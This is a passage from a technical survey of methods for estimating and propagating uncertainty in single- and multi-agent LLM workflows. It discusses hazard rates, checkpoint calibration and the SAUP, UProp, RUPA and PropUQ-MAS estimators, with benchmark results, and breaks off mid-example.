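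Proposition 2 shows that if every step must be right, the spread of mistakes can't explain a success rate below the prediction from short tasks. Suppose the first step is right 80% of the time, and the second is right 80% of the time after a correct first step but never after a wrong one. The run succeeds 64% of the time, the same as if mistakes did not spread, because a run with a wrong first step has already failed. The second step's average accuracy does fall to 64%, so the product of the two averages is 51%, which is lower than the run's actual success rate. Such a shortfall therefore means that the work also became harder for runs with no earlier mistake, for example because the conversation record had grown long.

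Average accuracy by step cannot distinguish between these explanations. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that this average fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, but it included runs that had already gone wrong.

The relevant quantity is the hazard, $1 - q_k$, the chance of a first error at step $k$. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard as a baseline for comparison with data. By February 2026 he had published a post titled "Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on", which *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would be enough to produce such a decline. In the mixture described above, the hazard falls from 5% at the first step to 1.2% at the twentieth because most of the harder tasks have failed and dropped out by then. Repeated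 runs of the same task are needed to distinguish this effect from an agent becoming more reliable as it works.

### What counts as a correct step

The size of the gap also depends on how an evaluator labels the steps. In the revenue example, the search agent returns the right figure in 40% of runs, and the analyst and the writer pass on whatever they receive. If a step is labeled correct when its figure matches the annual report, all three agents are correct 40% of the time and the product of their rates is 6.4%, although the workflow succeeds in 40% of runs. The product counts the same uncertainty three times, as the sum of the agents' entropies did. If a step is labeled correct when the agent does its own job, the rates are 40%, 100% and 100%, and their product matches the workflow's 40% success rate.

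When each step is judged only on its own job, multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct doesn't always give the probability that the run succeeds, as the coin example shows. Lin and colleagues describe another convention, in which a step is correct if the run can still succeed after it. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct, even if the agent makes mistakes and repairs them. But nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible, so it has to be estimated, which was the original problem.

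*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues for dropping step labels, because a long task often allows several good actions at each point. Instead, its agent forecasts the chance that the whole task will succeed at every step, and the evaluator compares each forecast with the final result.

### Overconfident steps

In practice, people multiply the confidences that an agent reports, $c_t$, because they don't know the true accuracies. Lin and colleagues separate the resulting error into two parts:

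$$\prod_t c_t - R = \Big(\prod_t c_t - \prod_t p_t\Big) - \Big(R - \prod_t p_t\Big).$$

The first bracket is the effect of misstated confidence, and the second is the effect of dependence between steps. The two often have opposite effects. If an agent reports 99% confidence at each of 20 steps but is right 95% of the time, the product of its reported confidences is 82%, while the product of its accuracies is 36%. Positive dependence raises the true success rate above 36%, which offsets part of the overestimate. If the product of reported confidences is far above the true success rate, this suggests that the steps are overconfident, since positive dependence alone would make the product too low.

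To measure both parts, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model released in 2024, answer chains of four unrelated questions. Each chain contained either school mathematics problems or trivia, and the model answered it in either one shared conversation or four separate ones. Each of these four conditions had 150 chains. The model stated confidence between 0.90 and 0.98 but answered only 73% to 79% of questions correctly. Multiplying the four stated confidences in each chain predicted that the model would get every answer right in 65% to 91% of chains, but it did so in only 29% to 42%.

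Errors were measurably correlated only for mathematics in a shared conversation, where the correlation was just 0.089. In that condition, the average product of stated confidences was 0.840, the product of accuracies was 0.372 and the true success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while dependence between errors raised the true success rate by only 0.048. A simple regression on summaries of the four confidences, such as their average and minimum, removed much of the miscalibration in every condition without modelling dependence.

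The correlations are small partly because of the experiment's design. The questions were unrelated and no answer depended on an earlier one, so the experiment left out the main way errors spread through a workflow.

### Dependence in long runs

In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks through text commands, each action changes what the agent can do next. Lin and colleagues gave agents up to 50 steps. One agent used Qwen3.5-9B in 512 runs of 134 games, and another used Llama-3.1-8B in 416 runs of the same games. The simulator's built-in planner can calculate how many steps remain to the goal. Under the main label, a step counted as correct if it did not increase that number.

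For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of step accuracies over 20 steps was 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had no wrong step by then. The gap of 13.2 percentage points was within the bound of 23.3 points. Over 50 steps, the product was 13.9%, while 27.4% of runs had no wrong step, and the bound had grown to 75.7 points, which is too large to be informative. Both gaps are in the direction that Proposition 2 predicts for positive correlation.

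Some of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between games. Comparing repeated runs of the same game removed that influence and lowered the correlation from 0.079 to 0.035. It was much higher (0.395) under a stricter label that required progress. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero under the main label but was 0.265 under the stricter one. The sign of the effect is fairly well supported for these two models, but its size depends heavily on the label.

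Stated confidence in individual steps was too low throughout the ALFWorld runs, whereas it had been too high in the question chains. In the ALFWorld runs, both parts of the error therefore lowered the product. An agent's bias on one kind of task evidently does not reliably predict its bias on another, although the models also differed here.

The first wrong step came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B, and average stated confidence at that step was above 0.84 for both models. In about 60% of the runs with a wrong step, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's affected runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the damage. The comparison is observational, so harder games may account for some of the low success rate.

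### Calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues also propose a way to score an agent's forecasts of success for the whole run. Trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE, applies the ordinary calibration error to forecasts made at chosen points, called checkpoints, during a run. The evaluator pairs each forecast with the final outcome of that run and bins the pairs by forecast. If bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ pairs, then

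$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\,\big|.$$

This needs no labels for individual steps and no assumption that errors are permanent. But pooling all checkpoints can hide large calibration errors at individual steps. Suppose 100 runs each have a forecast of 50% at the first step, and 60 succeed. Of the 100 runs, 50 reach the fifth step, where the forecast is again 50%, and 15 of those succeed. The forecasts are 10 points too low at the first step and 20 points too high at the fifth. But when the 150 forecasts are pooled, 75 are for runs that succeed, which matches the 50% forecast, so the TC-ECE is zero.

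An evaluator can detect the problem by calculating the signed gap, which is the average forecast minus the success rate, separately for early and late checkpoints. Lin and colleagues did this for the ALFWorld runs and for an agent that answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. That agent used Qwen2.5-32B and could take up to six steps. They repeated the test with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column compares the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number.

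| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | Did forecasts rank runs better than the step number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 points | +29 points | Slightly, but not reliably |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 points | +61 points | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 points | +42 points | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 points | +83 points | No |

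All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, correcting all the forecasts with a single curve reduced the pooled calibration error (TC-ECE) from 0.125 to 0.028, but barely changed the late errors. At the sixth step, which only 15 runs reached, the corrected forecasts were still 41 points too high.

The step number predicted outcomes well on ALFWorld because successful runs tended to finish early, so a run still going at step 40 was probably failing. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the forecasts. The 0.293 means that Llama's forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed. Correcting them brought the TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by turning almost every forecast into the average success rate, which can't be used to tell which runs will fail.

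A fair baseline for predicting whether a run will succeed must use only information available during the run. In the HotpotQA runs with Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of those that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit of six. Final length therefore predicts success well, but it isn't available to a monitor until the run ends. Differences between tasks can also inflate a monitor's score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that a pooled AUROC mostly compares runs of different tasks, and that early in a run, predictions of which attempts at the same task will succeed are close to chance.

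Other evidence supports the overconfidence but not the steady deterioration. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. Their calibration improved somewhat as the runs went on, with calibration error falling from 0.46 at the halfway point to 0.34 at the end. Lin and colleagues' long runs also covered only two small models on one simulated benchmark, too little to establish a general pattern.

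### From one agent to several

Proposition 2 applies unchanged to several agents if the workflow needs every agent to be right, because the algebra doesn't depend on which agent carries out a step. The measured correlations may not carry over. Lin and colleagues treat single-agent and multi-agent workflows separately because a single agent's errors are linked through its own earlier outputs, while the errors of several agents are also linked through shared training and the messages they exchange. None of their three experiments includes a hand-off between agents.

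Studies of several agents do find strong dependence between their errors. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that agents' errors were often more correlated when the agents worked in a chain or debated than when they answered separately. These correlations were much stronger on trivia than on school mathematics, whereas the only clear correlation in Lin and colleagues' question chains was in mathematics. The first result comes from agents answering the same question and the second from one model answering a series of unrelated questions, so a correlation measured in one setting is a poor estimate of the correlation in the other.

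Using a different model for each agent only partly prevents shared errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama models. When two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model were all wrong at once 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of this excess came from questions that were hard for every copy, which mixing models would not change.

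Dependence has the opposite effect when one agent serves as a backup for another. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time. If the workflow needs both to be right, it succeeds 64% of the time when their errors are independent and 80% when their errors always coincide. If it needs only one to be right, because a perfect judge would pick the right answer, its success rate falls from 96% with independent errors to 80% with coinciding ones. When errors coincide, a developer who multiplies probabilities as if they were independent will therefore underestimate the reliability of the chain of agents and overestimate the reliability of the checks on it.

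TC-ECE is easier to apply to multi-agent workflows than the measured correlations are, because it needs only a forecast at each checkpoint and the final outcome. A team could place a checkpoint at every hand-off and calculate the signed gap at each one. The step number would be a weaker baseline if every run passed through the same agents in the same order, because it would no longer show which runs were taking unusually long.

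## Benchmark tests of estimators for one agent working in steps

Agents' own forecasts of success were unreliable late in long runs. Researchers have also combined the uncertainty of every step into a single score, which should be higher for runs that fail. SAUP gives each step a weight, UProp samples alternatives to each step, and RUPA represents the run as a graph and passes uncertainty along its edges. All three usually predict failure better than plain entropy, but mostly by only a few hundredths in AUROC. None of them tests whether a later step relied on an earlier one.

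### SAUP: weighting the steps

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, present SAUP, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation. It is for agents that work in rounds of thought, action and observation, where the observation is whatever a search engine or other tool returns. For each round $i$, the method adds the entropy of the thought to the entropy of the action, both averaged over their length, to get an uncertainty $U_i$. It then gives the round a weight $W_i$ that depends on how far the agent seems to have gone off course. The score $S$ for a run of $N$ rounds is a weighted root mean square:

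$$S = \sqrt{\frac{W_1^2 U_1^2 + W_2^2 U_2^2 + \dots + W_N^2 U_N^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose all three steps of a run have an uncertainty of 0.2. The score is 0.2 if every weight is 1, but it rises to 0.38 if the last step has a weight of 3 because the agent has gone off topic. The agent is equally confident at each step in both cases.

The weights come from two distances. Inquiry drift is the distance between the user's question and the run so far, and the inference gap is that between a thought or action and the observation in the same round. Zhao and colleagues illustrate drift with an agent that looks into whether coffee helps with weight loss. The agent moves from metabolism to appetite, then finds that some commercial weight-loss programmes recommend coffee, and concludes that coffee is an effective way to lose weight. Its uncertainty stays low while its searches move steadily further from the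 question.

Zhao and colleagues measure both distances with RoBERTa, a small language model, further trained on questions about short passages. An earlier version of the paper, *SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), defines the distance between two texts as the inverse of this model's score.

The simplest way to set a weight is to add the two distances. The main version of SAUP instead uses a hidden Markov model, in which each step has an unobserved state, the state changes with fixed probabilities, and each state makes some observations more likely than others. Here the possible states are on course, moderately off course and far off course, and the observations are the two distances. SAUP uses the model to estimate the likely state at each step from the distances in a run, and that state determines the weight.

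Training this version requires people to label the states in example runs by hand. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow and expensive, that the labels contain mistakes, and that the weights may not carry over to more complex situations. They chose a hidden Markov model partly because it needs fewer labelled runs than larger neural networks do.

### How much SAUP's labels add

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents built with Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and GPT-4o, all released in 2024. The agents answered 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, ten multiple-choice questions per subject from MMLU, and 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several reasoning steps that the questions don't spell out. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models.

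| Method | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy without the earlier steps | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.607 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.645 |
| All steps, later ones weighted more | 0.753 | 0.628 | 0.681 |
| All steps, weighted by the two distances | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.790 |
| All steps, weighted by the hidden Markov model | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.793 |

Over all nine combinations of model and test, counting every step equally raised the average from 0.626 to 0.668, and weighting by distance raised it to 0.726. The hidden Markov model, which uses hand-made labels, reached 0.735, so a developer could get most of the benefit without labelling anything. In two combinations, a simpler method scored higher than the labelled version. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, equal weights scored 0.782 and the labelled version 0.778. With the larger Llama model on StrategyQA, the distances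 alone scored 0.809 and the labelled version 0.783.

SAUP's largest gain over existing measures was with the smaller Llama model on StrategyQA, where it scored 0.787 and semantic entropy scored 0.599. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, it beat the best existing measure by only 0.6 points.

SAUP's weights measure relevance, not dependence. In the revenue example, a confident search agent returns the company's revenue instead of the division's. That figure comes from the right report and closely matches the question, so both distances would probably be small and the score would stay low. Inquiry drift could also penalise an agent for a correct step, because a question that takes several look-ups often leads to an article whose subject isn't mentioned in the question.

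*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* (2026) adapts SAUP to agents working on software tasks from the SWE-Rebench benchmark. It replaces SAUP's learned distances with signals available through a model's API, so it doesn't need a separate model to compare texts.

### UProp: sampling alternatives at each step

Unlike SAUP, UProp tries to estimate the extrinsic part of a step's uncertainty separately. Duan and colleagues do this with samples:

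1. Run the agent ten times on the same task, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. At every step of each run, generate ten alternative outputs from the same history and continue with one of them.
3. Estimate the step's intrinsic uncertainty from the entropy of its alternatives.
4. Estimate its extrinsic uncertainty from how far the alternatives at earlier steps lie from the outputs chosen there.
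5. To score a particular final answer, combine the steps and average over the runs that ended in that answer.

If only three of the ten runs end in the answer, the score depends on those three.

The distance in the fourth step compares only the agent's short commands, such as a search and its keyword, and leaves out the reasoning before them. Duan and colleagues use approximate text matching because comparing meanings with another model would take too much computation over so many samples. But commands with similar text can lead to different evidence. One example in their instructions to the agent concerns the height of the High Plains in the United States. A search for "High Plains" finds only a page listing two regions of that name, while "High Plains (United States)" finds the right article.

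### What UProp's extrinsic estimate measures

Let $a$ be the output chosen at an earlier step and $b$ the output at the current step. Their pointwise mutual information is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(b;a) = \log\frac{p(b \mid a, x)}{p(b \mid x)}.$$

It is positive if choosing $a$ made $b$ more likely, and its average over all possible pairs of outputs is the mutual information. The numerator is the probability that the agent gives $b$ after $a$. The denominator is harder to find because it also depends on how often the agent would have given $b$ after each of the other outputs it could have chosen instead of $a$.

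Duan and colleagues estimate the denominator by assuming that similar earlier outputs lead to similar current ones. They take the probability of $b$ after $a$ and multiply it by a measure of how many alternatives $a_1, \dots, a_N$ were close to $a$:

$$\hat p(b \mid x) = p(b \mid a, x)\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\big(d(a_i, a)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two outputs and $K$, called a kernel, is a function that gives less weight to more distant alternatives. Combining the definition with this approximation, which are Equations 7 and 8 of the preprint, gives

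$$\widehat{\mathrm{PMI}}(b;a) = \log\frac{p(b \mid a, x)}{p(b \mid a, x)\sum_i K(d(a_i, a))} = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} K\big(d(a_i, a)\big).$$

The current step's probability cancels, so $b$ no longer appears in the formula. The estimate therefore measures how widely the earlier choices were spread, and it would be the same whether or not the current step depended on them. The approximation wrongly gives little or no weight to distant alternatives, as if the agent could never have produced $b$ after them.

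In the revenue example, suppose for simplicity that the kernel gives each identical alternative a weight of one tenth and every other alternative zero. If the search agent chose €480 million and six of its ten alternatives matched, the estimate is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. If it chose €400 million and four matched, the estimate is 1.32 bits. The average over many runs is 0.97 bits, which equals the analyst's true extrinsic uncertainty because the analyst's answer follows directly from the figure.

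If the analyst were instead an agent that ignored the revenue figure and looked up the number of employees, always answering 2,000, its true extrinsic uncertainty would be zero, but the estimate would still be 0.97 bits. With exact matching, UProp's estimate averages to the entropy of the earlier choices, which is the most uncertainty a later step could inherit from them.

An estimate of this kind can still help predict failure. An agent whose earlier choices vary widely may be working on a hard task or lack a clear plan, and either would make failure more likely. But a high value does not identify a step that inherited a doubtful result.

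### UProp's results

Duan and colleagues tested five models released in 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. The benchmarks included AgentBench-OS and a sample of 200 StrategyQA questions. AgentBench-OS has 144 tasks, such as counting the files in a directory, that an agent carries out by typing commands into a Linux computer. The strongest simple baseline averaged the entropy of the steps over the same sampled runs.

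UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 on AgentBench-OS, compared with 0.748 for averaged entropy. On StrategyQA, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. More than half of the average gain on StrategyQA came from Gemma 2, for which AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.766. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 0.623 to 0.604.

The samples were also small. With 144 tasks, about a third of which succeed, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. Comparisons between methods are more precise because each method scored the same runs, but the published tables give no margins of error.

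Duan and colleagues also measured how accuracy on StrategyQA improved as they discarded the most uncertain answers. Averaged over the full range of discard rates, accuracy was 76.4% with UProp and 75.1% with averaged entropy. On AgentBench-OS, choosing the least uncertain of ten attempts raised the success rate, and the gain was largest with UProp.

### The ablation overstates the extrinsic part

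An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. The last column of the AgentBench-OS results below shows the simple baseline.

| Model | UProp | Without extrinsic part | Without intrinsic part | Averaged entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.770 | 0.768 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.717 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.813 | 0.765 | 0.794 | 0.760 |
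| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.767 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.704 | 0.652 | 0.684 | 0.707 |
| Average | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.740 | 0.748 |

Removing the extrinsic part lowered UProp's AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 points, which Duan and colleagues take as evidence that this part is essential. But the remaining intrinsic score did worse than averaged entropy for every model except Gemma 2. Both scores use the entropy of individual steps, so some other part of UProp must have weakened the intrinsic score. One possible cause is that UProp uses only the runs ending in the answer being scored, while averaged entropy uses all ten. Some of the extrinsic part's apparent contribution then only makes up for performance lost elsewhere in the method.

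A developer who already averages entropy over the steps would gain 2.3 points on average by switching to UProp. The change ranges from a loss of 0.3 points for Qwen2.5 to a gain of 5.3 for Gemma 2.

The column without the intrinsic part is more favourable to the method. Its average of 0.740 is close to that of averaged entropy, even though, because of the cancellation, it depends only on how similar the agent's earlier commands were to one another. The variation among earlier commands is therefore informative on its own, and measuring it requires no token probabilities.

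### Why the extrinsic part seems to dominate later steps

Duan and colleagues also calculated what share of each step's estimated uncertainty was extrinsic. Intrinsic uncertainty made up much of the total in the first few steps, and extrinsic uncertainty dominated after that. GPT-4.1 Nano was a partial exception because the two shares were nearly equal at its last step on StrategyQA. Duan and colleagues conclude that inherited uncertainty matters more as a run goes on.

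The way the estimate is calculated could produce this pattern. The first step has no earlier outputs, so all its uncertainty is intrinsic by definition. At step $t$, the extrinsic estimate is a sum of $t-1$ terms, one for each earlier step. With exact matching, this sum equals, on average, the entropy of the whole run up to that point, which can't fall as the run gets longer.

Suppose an agent makes ten unrelated choices, each between two equally likely options. Every step has 1 bit of intrinsic uncertainty and no extrinsic uncertainty, because no choice affects another. The estimate gives the tenth step 9 bits of extrinsic uncertainty, or 90% of its estimated total. The true extrinsic uncertainty cannot exceed the step's true total, which is 1 bit here, but the estimate has no such limit.

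The kernel may add to the problem. The version printed in the preprint gives about 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, even for ten identical samples, where the estimate should be zero. If the experiments used this kernel, every earlier step would have added a large constant to the extrinsic part, whatever the agent did. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, found no official implementation when they set out to test UProp, despite the promise of code in the preprint. The problem is therefore established only for the printed formula, and the experiments may have used a different scale.

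This growth affects UProp's final score less than it affects the reported shares. The score uses the relative increase in each step's uncertainty due to the extrinsic part, a measure Duan and colleagues introduced to make runs of different lengths comparable. The score could therefore be useful for ranking runs even if the shares are a poor measure of how much uncertainty a step inherits.

### RUPA: passing uncertainty through a graph

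The method that Ma and colleagues propose, Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents or RUPA, starts from the objection that a run is not a simple chain. An early mistake does little harm if later steps ignore it, and a small misunderstanding can ruin a run if many later steps use it. RUPA turns the record of a run into a graph with nodes for the user's instructions, the agent's steps, its tool calls and the replies. It draws arrows to each new step from a window of five recent ones, according to seven relations:

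| Relation | What it connects to the current step | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The step immediately before | 0.35 |
| Latest | The most recent reply or user instruction | 0.75 |
| Repetition | A step with very similar reasoning or tool use | 0.95 |
| Feedback | A reply that shows an error or is empty | 0.85 |
| Progression | A step that the current one continues | 0.65 |
| Parallel | A different approach to the same task | 0.45 |
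| Goal alignment | The original task | Calculated from similarity |

Simple rules determine which relations apply. Words such as "therefore" and "next" indicate progression, "instead" indicates a parallel approach, and "error" or "timeout" in a tool's reply indicates feedback. A separate model measures how similar two steps are. The rules need no information about how the run ended, but their inferences about dependence are based on wording and aren't tested by changing an earlier step.

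Each arrow from step $i$ to step $t$ has a weight $w_{it}$. This is the strength of the relation multiplied by a coefficient for its type and reduced by 20% for each further step back. The coefficients come from unlabelled training runs and are larger for relations whose strength varies more. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the uncertainty arriving through the graph is

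$$G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it}\,(P_i + Q_{it})}{\sum_i w_{it}},$$

where $P_i$ is the accumulated score of the earlier step and $Q_{it}$ is larger when the current step has less in common with the original task. With the default settings, the new step's score is

$$P_t = U_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,m_t.$$

The local term $U_t$ is the entropy of the agent's output. For a reply from a tool, $U_t$ is instead a measure of visible problems, such as an error or an empty result. The last term, $m_t$, is an average of all earlier scores, weighted toward recent steps.

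Suppose the search step in the revenue example has a local score of 0.6, while the analyst and the writer have local scores of zero and stay on task. If each later step has an arrow only from the one before, all three end up with a score of 0.6. The analyst is confident in its division, but the figure it received is still uncertain. If the search agent returned the wrong figure with complete confidence, all three scores would be zero.

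The additive formula also makes scores rise with the number of steps, even when no step is more doubtful than the one before. If every step has a local score of 0.2 and the other conditions are the same, the first four accumulated scores are 0.20, 0.40, 0.57 and 0.73. The step number alone was a good predictor of failure in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs. Ma and colleagues don't compare RUPA with the step number, so some of RUPA's success could come from run length.

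Their test of early detection partly addresses this concern. They cut off MiniMax-M2.7 runs after a fixed number of steps, which removes most differences in length, and RUPA still predicted failure better than the other methods on two benchmarks.

### RUPA's results on newer models

Ma and colleagues tested six openly available models with 26 to 230 billion parameters on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (software tasks in a command-line terminal) and GAIA (complex questions for a general assistant). They compared RUPA with SAUP, UProp and Tracer, which combines warning signs from the whole interaction. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three benchmarks.

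| Model | Entropy | SAUP | UProp | Tracer | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.743 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.718 |
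| Average | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.663 | 0.670 | 0.706 |

RUPA had the highest average score for every model and ranked first in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Its clearest shortfall was with GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where it scored 0.577 and UProp scored 0.716. Scores depended more on the model than on the method. RUPA's averages ranged from 0.577 to 0.861 across models, while its lead over plain entropy averaged 7 points.

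The table is also the best available check on the two older methods, SAUP and UProp, because every method scored the same runs. In Ma and colleagues' comparison the two are almost equal, about 3 points above plain entropy. UProp's lead of 2.7 points over entropy is close to the 2.3 points that Duan and colleagues found on AgentBench-OS. The original papers show a much larger gap between the two methods on StrategyQA, with 0.793 for SAUP and 0.628 for UProp, but those figures come from different models and questions.

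The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Ma and colleagues had to write their own versions of both, and they gave the sampling methods three samples per query, whereas Duan and colleagues used ten. Ma and colleagues also don't specify which of SAUP's weightings they used.

Simple baselines can be sensitive to how researchers calculate them. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the probability of the agent's text had an AUROC of 0.205, compared with 0.547 for the same model and measure on τ²-bench in the main results. Ma and colleagues describe 0.205 as close to random guessing, but reversing the score would have given 0.795, which is higher than any method's AUROC for that model in the main results.

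The ablation supports the claim that the arrows matter. With MiniMax-M2.7, AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.689 without propagation and to 0.681 when random arrows replaced the real ones, so passing uncertainty along the wrong arrows was slightly worse than not passing it at all. Removing the graph also lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a score flags failed runs without flagging successful ones, from 0.805 to 0.642. On this measure the ablation has the same weakness as UProp's, because the weakened version did worse than plain entropy, a simple baseline that scored 0.749.

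It is less clear that the arrows work by tracing inherited errors. Repetition has the highest strength of the six fixed relations, and in failed runs the step with the highest risk averaged a repetition score of 0.981. An agent that keeps issuing the same command is probably stuck, which is a sign of failure whether or not an earlier result was wrong. The ablation doesn't test the relations separately, so it can't show how much of RUPA's advantage comes from detecting loops.

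One test more closely matches the case of a confident agent with a doubtful starting point. Ma and colleagues grouped MiniMax-M2.7's GAIA runs by entropy and examined the group in which the agent seemed most certain. Within this group, measures based on token probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.5, while RUPA reached about 0.85. This shows that the record of a run can be used to detect problems that don't show up in the agent's local confidence. The size of the effect is less certain, since RUPA's AUROC over all of the model's GAIA runs was only 0.736.

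Ma and colleagues also used the scores to guide the agent, which sampled several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest score. On Terminal-Bench 2, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 7.9% with random choices to 20.2%. Using entropy to choose gave 11.2%. Yet RUPA's AUROC for the same model and benchmark was 0.5, no better than guessing. Both results can hold because AUROC mostly compares runs of different tasks, while the agent only has to compare actions within one task.

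## Benchmark tests of estimators for several communicating agents

RUPA has to infer from the wording of a run which earlier steps an agent relied on. When several agents work together, the software that passes their messages records which agent received each one, so the arrows of the execution graph are known. PropUQ-MAS, Liu and colleagues' method, passes uncertainty along these arrows from agent to agent. Two other methods, MATU and UMAS, give the whole workflow a single score. All three usually predict errors better than measures based only on the final answer. For PropUQ-MAS and UMAS, most of the gain comes from including the earlier agents, and a smaller part comes from estimating how much each agent influenced the next.

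### Why a chain is not enough

Suppose the analyst in the revenue example gets the division's revenue from the search agent and the number of employees from a personnel agent. The revenue is wrong in 20% of runs and the number of employees in 10%. The analyst needs both, so if the two errors are independent, its answer is wrong in 28% of runs (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), even with perfect arithmetic.

In a chain, each step has only one predecessor. If the personnel agent ran second, a chain would include an arrow from the search agent to the personnel agent, even though the personnel agent never saw the search agent's figure. A chain also cannot represent an analyst that trusts one of its sources and challenges the other. An execution graph gives the analyst two parents, and each arrow can have its own strength.

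### The PropUQ-MAS rule

Let $u_v$ be the local uncertainty of node $v$, which covers only the node's own errors. Let $r_p$ be the propagated uncertainty of a source $p$ that $v$ reads, which also covers the errors $p$ inherited. The arrow from $p$ to $v$ has an acceptance weight $\alpha_{pv}$, the estimated chance that $v$ adopts a wrong message from $p$ without challenging it.

A source passes on an error if its output is wrong and the agent accepts it, which has probability $\alpha_{pv} r_p$. Liu and colleagues assume that an agent's output is wrong only if the agent makes an error of its own or accepts at least one wrong message. Its output is therefore right only if it avoids all of these events. If they are independent, the chances of avoiding them multiply:

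$$1 - r_v = (1-u_v)\prod_{p}\,(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p),$$

$$r_v = 1-(1-u_v)\prod_{p}\,(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p).$$

The product covers all the sources the agent read. An agent with no sources keeps its local uncertainty. The calculation moves forward through the graph, visiting each node once, so it needs only one run of the workflow.

This formula is a version of the noisy-OR model from probability theory, in which any one of several causes is enough to produce an effect. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another method, HalluProp, that uses noisy-OR before a run starts. HalluProp bases each agent's risk on how well its role fits the request.

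Liu and colleagues estimate an agent's local uncertainty from either the probability of its text or its stated confidence. The acceptance weight is harder to estimate because it depends on how the agent responds to wrong messages, and nobody knows during a run which ones are wrong. They therefore ask each agent, after it answers, to rate from 0 to 1 how much its response reuses each message it received.

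### The painter problem

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four painters work on a mansion for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each painter worked. The answer is 9 hours a day for 21 days, or 189 hours. Two of the three upstream agents wrongly divided this by four, and a summarizer adopted their answer.

| Source | Its answer | Its uncertainty | Acceptance weight | Chance of passing on an error |
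|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics agent | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Science agent | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Code agent | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The summarizer answered 47.25 with a local uncertainty of only 0.10. The rule gives

$$r = 1 - 0.90 \times 0.82 \times 0.73 \times 0.985 = 0.469.$$

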